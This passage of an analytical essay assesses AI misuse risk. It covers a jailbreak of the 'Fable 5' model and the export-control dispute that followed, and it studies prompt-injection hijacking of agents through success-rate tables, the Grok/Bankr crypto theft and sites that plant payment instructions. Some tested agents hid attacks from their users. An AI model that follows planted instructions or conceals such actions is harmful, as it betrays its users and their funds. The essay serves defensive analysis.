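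Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. *The Once And Future Fable #3* (thezvi), a commentary hostile to the government's decision, quotes her account of the report. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request, but a second got through, and after several manual steps they had scripts for testing repairs to the code. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

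Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these tests are right, the jailbreak unlocked nothing new and would be level 0 on Anthropic's scale.

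The government's official reason for the restrictions concerned foreign militaries. Reuters reports from a copy of Lutnick's letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times).

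Officials also gave reporters reasons for the controls that had little to do with the bypass itself. Two White House officials say in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* that the administration had begun considering sanctions weeks earlier. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access and, by the officials' account, took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly revoked that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denies that Anthropic withheld the name. The two officials saw Amazon's finding as the latest in a series of lapses. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had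 moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while the officials judged it by the model behind the safeguards. One official told Axios that no other company's model was a national security threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos. Both approaches are reasonable. A bypass shows that safeguards can fail, which is evidence about p, and the model's full ability determines how large v could be if they fail more badly.

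Anthropic's comparison shows that this demonstration was harmless, because weaker models succeeded on the same code. It doesn't show that the bypass would have failed on a flaw only a model of Mythos's ability could find. The researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and finding these doesn't show that a model can find anything others can't. The direct test would be to try the bypass on flaws that the weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials did not point to any flaw that only Fable 5 could find. CNAS called the severity contested and cited Fable 5's model card, according to which UK AISI had jailbroken the model for single exchanges within hours and extended the method to agents within days. That gives some support to the officials' worry,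 although thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic had a lot at stake because it had filed confidentially to go public, investors valued it at more than $900 billion, and its best product was offline. It also chose the models for the comparison, ran the tests and then wrote the scale on which its own case rates 0. But most of those models are publicly available, so others could repeat the tests, and Amazon is helping to draft the scale. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

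The government was not a neutral judge either. Earlier in 2026, it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The legal basis was also doubtful. Export control specialists told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access, which is how people use these models.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.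 This outcome doesn't show how serious the bypass was, because Anthropic would have had to fix it to get its models back online even if it was minor.

### What happens as the baseline rises

Existing tools affect how a jailbreak is rated and also what Anthropic decides Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix those that many models can find. Requests that Fable 5 refuses today may therefore become acceptable once competitors catch up.

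Attackers can keep using open-weight models whatever companies or governments do, so these models are the most reliable part of the baseline. For the same reason, Kimi K2.7 is the most informative model in Anthropic's comparison. UK AISI cites 2025 estimates that put open models four to eight months behind the frontier. If that gap still holds, an ability that is available only through a jailbreak today will be available without one in less than a year.

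The next frontier model will bring abilities that open models don't yet have, so a lead can persist even though each particular advantage expires. Whether that lead adds damage depends on how the value of a successful attack grows with capability. This illustration uses the three possibilities from the earlier calculation of damage over a year. Capability doubles every 4.3 months, and open models are one doubling behind. The totals are for an attacker with a jailbroken frontier model, and added damage is measured against the open model. Attempts and success rates stay the same, and the jailbreak doesn't reduce the model's ability.

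| How the value of an attack grows | Total at the start | Added at the start | Total after 13 months | Added after 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles with capability | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Gains one unit with each doubling | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Stops at twice its starting level | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, added damage grows as fast as total damage, so the rising baseline gives no protection. In the second, total damage quadruples while added damage doesn't change. In the third, the open model catches up because the frontier model's extra ability no longer helps the attacker.

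A jailbreak tax can also eliminate the lead. In the first row, after 13 months, a jailbroken frontier model is worth 8 to the attacker and the open model 4. If the jailbreak halved the frontier model's value, the attacker would do just as well with the open model. Jailbreaks would then add nothing, even though the damage an attacker could do with the open model had grown eightfold, from 0.5 to 4. With the 40% average loss in Zhu and colleagues' agent test, the jailbroken model would be worth 4.8 and add only 0.8. With the loss of less than 1% that OpenAI measured for its best jailbreak, nearly the whole lead would remain. If open models were two doublings behind instead of one, some of the lead would remain after any of these losses.

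Total damage can therefore grow fast even when added damage is low. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic defended its safeguards by saying they make Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. That standard is fair for one company, which can't prevent harm by withholding what its competitors sell, but it doesn't limit total damage if every company applies it. Suppose each new release raises the damage attackers can do by 10% over what was available before. An assessor might call each increase small, but after ten releases attackers could do about 2.6 times as much damage. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that the stakes of misuse rise with every model release. That can be true of total damage even if most reported jailbreaks are level 0.

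The baseline is much lower in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. So the same model may have added nothing in Amazon's security tests but could still add a lot in biology. Anthropic's judgement about biology is also easier to believe than its judgement about Amazon's report, because the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked even though it expected this to frustrate legitimate users.

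### Weaker models for flagged requests, stronger ones for vetted users

Developers can limit what a jailbreak unlocks by keeping the strongest abilities away from most requests. When a classifier flags a security request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, which is also less capable than Fable 5 in that field. An attacker whose jailbreak fails gets only the help that the weaker model's own safeguards allow.

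This limits added damage only if the weaker model is no better than what the attacker could use anyway. In the first row of the table, the frontier model is worth 8 and the open model 4 after 13 months. Suppose the attacker gets past the classifier 1% of the time. If the fallback model is also worth 4, the attacker gains an average of 0.04 over the open model. If it is worth 5, the average gain is about 1.03, roughly 25 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from requests the classifier caught. With a classifier this good, a developer would do more harm by choosing too strong a fallback model than by letting a few more jailbreaks through. These figures don't account for the fallback model's own safeguards, which would reduce the gain.

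Flagging too many requests also keeps legitimate users from doing their work. Anthropic says its August update cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly through better recognition of harmless medical and educational questions. Fable 5 still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't yet use it for much of their work. Security professionals have a similar problem. Penetration testers, who break into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses, make many of the same requests as criminals. Anthropic expects to block those requests until it has better ways of confirming who is asking.

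Giving vetted users a less restricted version addresses this problem, because a company that has already checked a user's identity and purpose doesn't have to infer them from a prompt. Mythos 5 works this way for Glasswing partners, and Anthropic has started a similar programme for life scientists. Most people with limited skill and resources would not pass such checks, so they could get the strongest abilities only by jailbreaking the public version.

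The vetting can fail too. Anthropic revoked the South Korean company's access only after officials found it among the recipients of Mythos. Each additional organisation with access also adds employees who could misuse the model and passwords that someone could steal. A thief with a vetted user's password wouldn't need a jailbreak for the tasks that user is allowed to do. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model didn't reach it, but his attempt shows that restricted models attract thieves.

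### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities by its announcement in April. Early access like this gives defenders a head start over anyone using an unguarded open model, roughly four to eight months if the estimated lag of open models applies to finding flaws.

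Controls on a model can use up part of that time. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations only after two weeks. Moussouris argued that the controls should be lifted because defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. Her argument is strong for finding flaws, but fixing them is a separate task and may be slower.

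Attackers can use a flaw until someone has found it, written a patch and persuaded the owners of the affected systems to install it. Entries in the US defence agency's contest produced 11 patches for 18 flaws. At that rate, defenders would leave about 390 of every thousand flaws without a patch. The contest is a small and unusual sample, and CSIS lists several newer tools from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic that are meant to repair software as well as search it for flaws. But the contest counted patches written, and many organisations take a long time to install them.

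A repair can help attackers for a while. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a vulnerability or from the patch that fixes it, which is one reason it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. If models make building these exploits fast and easy, system owners will have less time to install each patch safely. The defenders' advantage would then depend on how quickly hospitals, schools and small companies update their systems, and better models do little to speed that up.

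Patching seems to work against attackers of limited skill. The FortiGate attackers gave up on patched systems, but no patch would have stopped them from guessing passwords. Finding and patching more flaws therefore protects people from only some of the recorded attacks.

To tell whether patching keeps pace, researchers would need to know what share of the flaws that AI models find have an installed fix before an attacker uses them. CSIS describes a new US clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, that coordinates the discovery and repair of vulnerabilities with AI. It could publish this figure separately for large companies and for the smaller organisations that unskilled attackers tend to hit. If the share fell as models improved, attackers would be gaining more from the new models than defenders were, even if every reported jailbreak were level 0.

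## When the attacker hijacks someone else's AI agent

An attacker may not need a software flaw, which a patch could close, if a company's AI agent already has access to the company's accounts. She can give the agent her own instructions and use it to harm the person or company it works for.

Prompt injections hide an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. They work because language models take in everything as text and, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, have no formal way to tell instructions from data. An agent that follows the planted text uses its owner's passwords, tools and permissions to do what the attacker wants. For example, an assistant asked to summarise someone's inbox may also send the messages to a stranger. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic considers the danger greatest when an agent can both read private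 data and act on its user's behalf.

Skill may matter even less when an attacker hijacks an agent than when she misuses a model herself. Novices in the hacking trials had to break into a system and then move through it, whereas a hijacked agent is already logged in and does the skilled work. The attacker has to write a text and put it where agents will read it, and one text on a public page can affect every agent that visits. Knowing the victim helped little in one AgentDojo test, where an attack on GPT-4o worked 45.8% of the time when it named nobody and 47.7% when it correctly named the user and the model. A wrong name cut its success by half.

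Wording mattered much more. Finding words that work on a well-defended model takes skill, but other people can copy them. In the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 63 nearly identical attacks by one participant worked on nine models.

### Three quantities behind the loss

Suppose that n agents read the same planted text. Then

expected loss = n × f × c × a

where f is the share of agents that follow the text, c is the share of those that manage to complete the planted task, and a is the value that each agent's permissions let it reach. In the formula used earlier, f takes the place of p, and c × a takes the place of v.

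Suppose 10,000 agents read an instruction to send money to the attacker. Two percent follow it, 90% of those succeed, and each successful agent sends all the money it can access, which is one account holding $1,000. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.9 × $1,000, or $180,000. A year later, better training has cut the share that follow the instruction to 1%, but users now give their agents access to ten such accounts instead of one. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 × $10,000, or $900,000. The loss is five times as large even though agents follow the instruction half as often. To keep the loss at $180,000, the share that follow the instruction would have had to fall to 0.2%.

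Most tests report a single success rate, which combines f and c. AgentDojo can separate them because it also gives the agent each planted task as an ordinary request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. If an agent completes a task 50% of the time when its own user asks, and an attack gets the task done 20% of the time, the agent probably followed the planted text in about 40% of cases.

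In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models on simulated email, messaging, travel and banking tasks, and found that the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They attribute this to weak models often failing at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, never completed a planted task that required both booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal details, though it often managed one of the two.

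An AI agent's incompetence is a much weaker protection now that agents can work for hours. For a single payment, c is probably close to its maximum of 1, so better models can't raise it much. They can still raise it for longer tasks, where small gains at each step add up.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

Anthropic's card compares attacks on four Claude models, all using extended thinking and no extra safeguards. Attackers could try each scenario many times. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

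| Setting (attempts per scenario) | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (10) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 29.7% (71) | 0.93% (9) | 3.7% (11) |
| Coding (200) | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.45% (8) | 0.31% (7) | 0.56% (13) |
| Graphical interface (200) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.82% (4) | 2.25% (4) | 0.54% (1) |

Opus 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8 in every setting, but more capable models didn't always resist better. In the browser, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on the less capable Sonnet 5. Extra thinking had no consistent effect either. Without it, Opus 4.8 was less vulnerable in the browser (17.8%) but more vulnerable in coding (17.4%).

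Earlier browser tests by Anthropic support the same conclusion. Attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against both Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, so the newer model was no more resistant. New safeguards around the models cut those rates to 2.0% and 1.9%, respectively.

Rates from different years are hard to compare because the attacks change too. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts on coding tasks. The later Opus 4.8 did much worse in the table above, most likely because the attackers had improved. On a graphical interface, attackers broke 78.6% of the scenarios for Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts, compared with 50% for Opus 4.8 and about 7% for Opus 5. That is a large improvement if the scenarios were comparable.

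OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a large gain in resistance to instructions hidden in outside content, from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79%. The share of successful attacks therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against an automated attacker, which is a safety measure and not a by-product of general ability. The test uses the same attacker, so the result may overstate the model's resistance.

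Tests by different organisations don't always agree on which models are easiest to hijack. In OpenAI's own tests of the GPT-5.6 family, Sol, the flagship, was the easiest and Luna the hardest, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The order was reversed in a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic ran, where attackers got through within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 43.9% against Luna. The figure for Anthropic's Opus 5 was 2.0%, but Anthropic chose which results to publish about its own product. Outside tests can give higher rates. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that planted instructions compromised 19.6% of runs on average, from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even Haiku completed only 52.6% of its users' own tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% otherwise, so an injection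 can do harm without stealing anything.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack got through to Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the attack would have succeeded about 99% of the time within a hundred, so it seems to fail in some situations however often the attacker tries. The rate over many attempts matters for a criminal who keeps emailing the same company, although repeated attempts may give her away. For text on a public web page, the single-attempt rate matters more, because the attacker gets one try at each of many agents. At a rate of 0.21%, a page that 100,000 agents read would still hijack about 210 of them.

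### Thefts and attempted thefts

The clearest recorded loss happened in May 2026 and involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankr, a service whose agent trades cryptocurrency on instructions posted there. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that an attacker got Grok to post a reply containing a transfer command. Bankr's agent treated the reply as an order and sent about $200,000 in tokens to the attacker, who returned 80% of the money.

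Grok's wallet held a membership token that expanded its permission to make transfers, and Attack of the Fanboy (2026) reports that the attacker had sent the token there. Bankr had once blocked its agent from acting on Grok's replies, but left the block out of the latest version. The money moved because Bankr let Grok's public posts authorise its agent's payments, and because an outsider could expand the wallet's permissions. A more capable chatbot might still have refused to post the command.

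Two weeks later, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its users' wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more, while Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System After Hacker Breaches 14 Crypto* (2026) reports that three wallets linked to the attacker held $440,000. Bankr promised to refund everyone. The cause is disputed, so the case shouldn't count as a confirmed hijacking. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed the link between Grok and Bankr's agent, but he was quoting a reply that Bankr's own bot had posted. One victim suspected that the attacker had obtained his wallet's private keys, which would make this an ordinary theft.

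Criminals are also setting traps for agents in general. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden instructions for visiting agents to pay a small fee. Zscaler ran 26 models against one of these sites in an isolated test, and four paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also did worst in the Gray Swan contest. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site asked for, so there is no evidence that the trap has made any money.

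The record therefore consists of one confirmed theft of moderate size, one disputed case and some failed or unproven attempts. Victims may overlook a small payment or blame it on a mistake by the agent, so losses could be larger than reports suggest. But these cases are too few to support any claim about a trend across model generations.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

An owner can cap the loss by limiting what the agent can access. If each of the 10,000 agents in the example could pay only from an account holding $50, the total loss couldn't exceed $500,000 even if all of them followed the instruction. At the 1% rate, the expected loss would be $4,500 instead of $900,000.

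Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defense in which the agent chose the tools it needed before reading any outside material and had no access to the rest. Attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with nearly half the time for similar attacks on the undefended model. The defense works well when the user's task only requires reading and the attacker's requires sending something. It fails when the agent can't plan its tools in advance, or when the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's. For example, an agent that pays bills needs a payment tool, which an attacker could also use. The tools overlapped in this way in 17% of the test cases. If all the remaining successes came from those cases, the attack still worked in about 44% of them, so the restriction gave almost no protection there.

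Spending limits cover some of that gap. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports a security executive's advice to give agents read-only access where possible and a separate account with a small balance for purchases. He also warns that banks tend to treat an agent's purchases as authorised, which leaves the customer with the loss. The advice is sensible but untested, and attackers may adapt to it. A Zscaler researcher suspects that the fake websites asked for only $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. A limit on each payment caps what one victim loses at a time but does not reduce the number of victims.

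Requiring a person to approve payments should help however capable the model is, provided that the person sees the real payee and amount, not just the agent's summary. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed it from the user, and thousands of attacks met that standard. The agent also has to warn the person before it acts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test in which an agent called Manus told its owner about a malicious email after running the code it contained. The company has since fixed that flaw. None of these studies measured how often people reject a payment planted by an attacker, and someone who approves dozens of genuine payments each day may stop reading them closely.

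Software can do some of the checking. Anthropic's strongest protection screens the material an agent receives and blocks actions that look dangerous. In the browser test, it cut successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8, and to zero for the three newer models. With no successes in 1,290 attempts, the true rate for each could still be as high as about 0.2%. When Opus 4.8 used a graphical interface, screening only the incoming material cut the rate much less, from 7.14% to 5.11%. So the check on actions may account for most of the reduction in the browser test, though Anthropic doesn't report its effect separately. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also notes that OpenAI conceded last December that the problem may never be fully solved.

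A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. One model plans the work without reading outside material, while isolated models read it and return only limited results. Microsoft's FIDES, described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, aims for a similar separation by controlling how information flows through the agent. Untrusted text can't override rules of this kind, so their protection should last as models change. But they don't stop an attacker who only wants to corrupt the result. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with hidden text that makes the agent recommend that hotel.

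### Capability or delegated authority?

On this evidence, damage from hijacked agents depends more on the authority people give their agents than on the models' capability. How often agents follow planted text depends mostly on safety training and safeguards. The newest models follow it less often, so in this respect progress is currently reducing the damage. When models were weak, greater capability did make agents more likely to complete a planted task, but for simple thefts that effect has probably ended. Owners and the companies that build agents determine how much a successful attack can take.

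Capability may still matter indirectly, because people are likely to give a more competent agent more access. A survey cited by TechRadar found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show whether access grows as models improve. If it does, better models would increase losses because owners would entrust more to them, even as each model became harder to hijack.

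An experiment could separate the effect of model capability from that of broader permissions. Researchers would give an older and a newer model the same simulated accounts, once with narrow permissions and once with broad ones, and expose all four combinations to the same planted texts and to new ones written for each model. They would record how often the agent followed the text, how often it finished the task and how much money it moved. If the newer model lost more at the same permissions, capability would be adding to the damage. Broader permissions would be the cause if the newer model lost less and losses rose only when permissions widened.

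Companies that run agents could look for the same pattern in their own records, since they sometimes change an agent's model without changing its permissions, or the reverse. They would have to account for changes in the number of attacks and publish losses that their customers would prefer to keep private.
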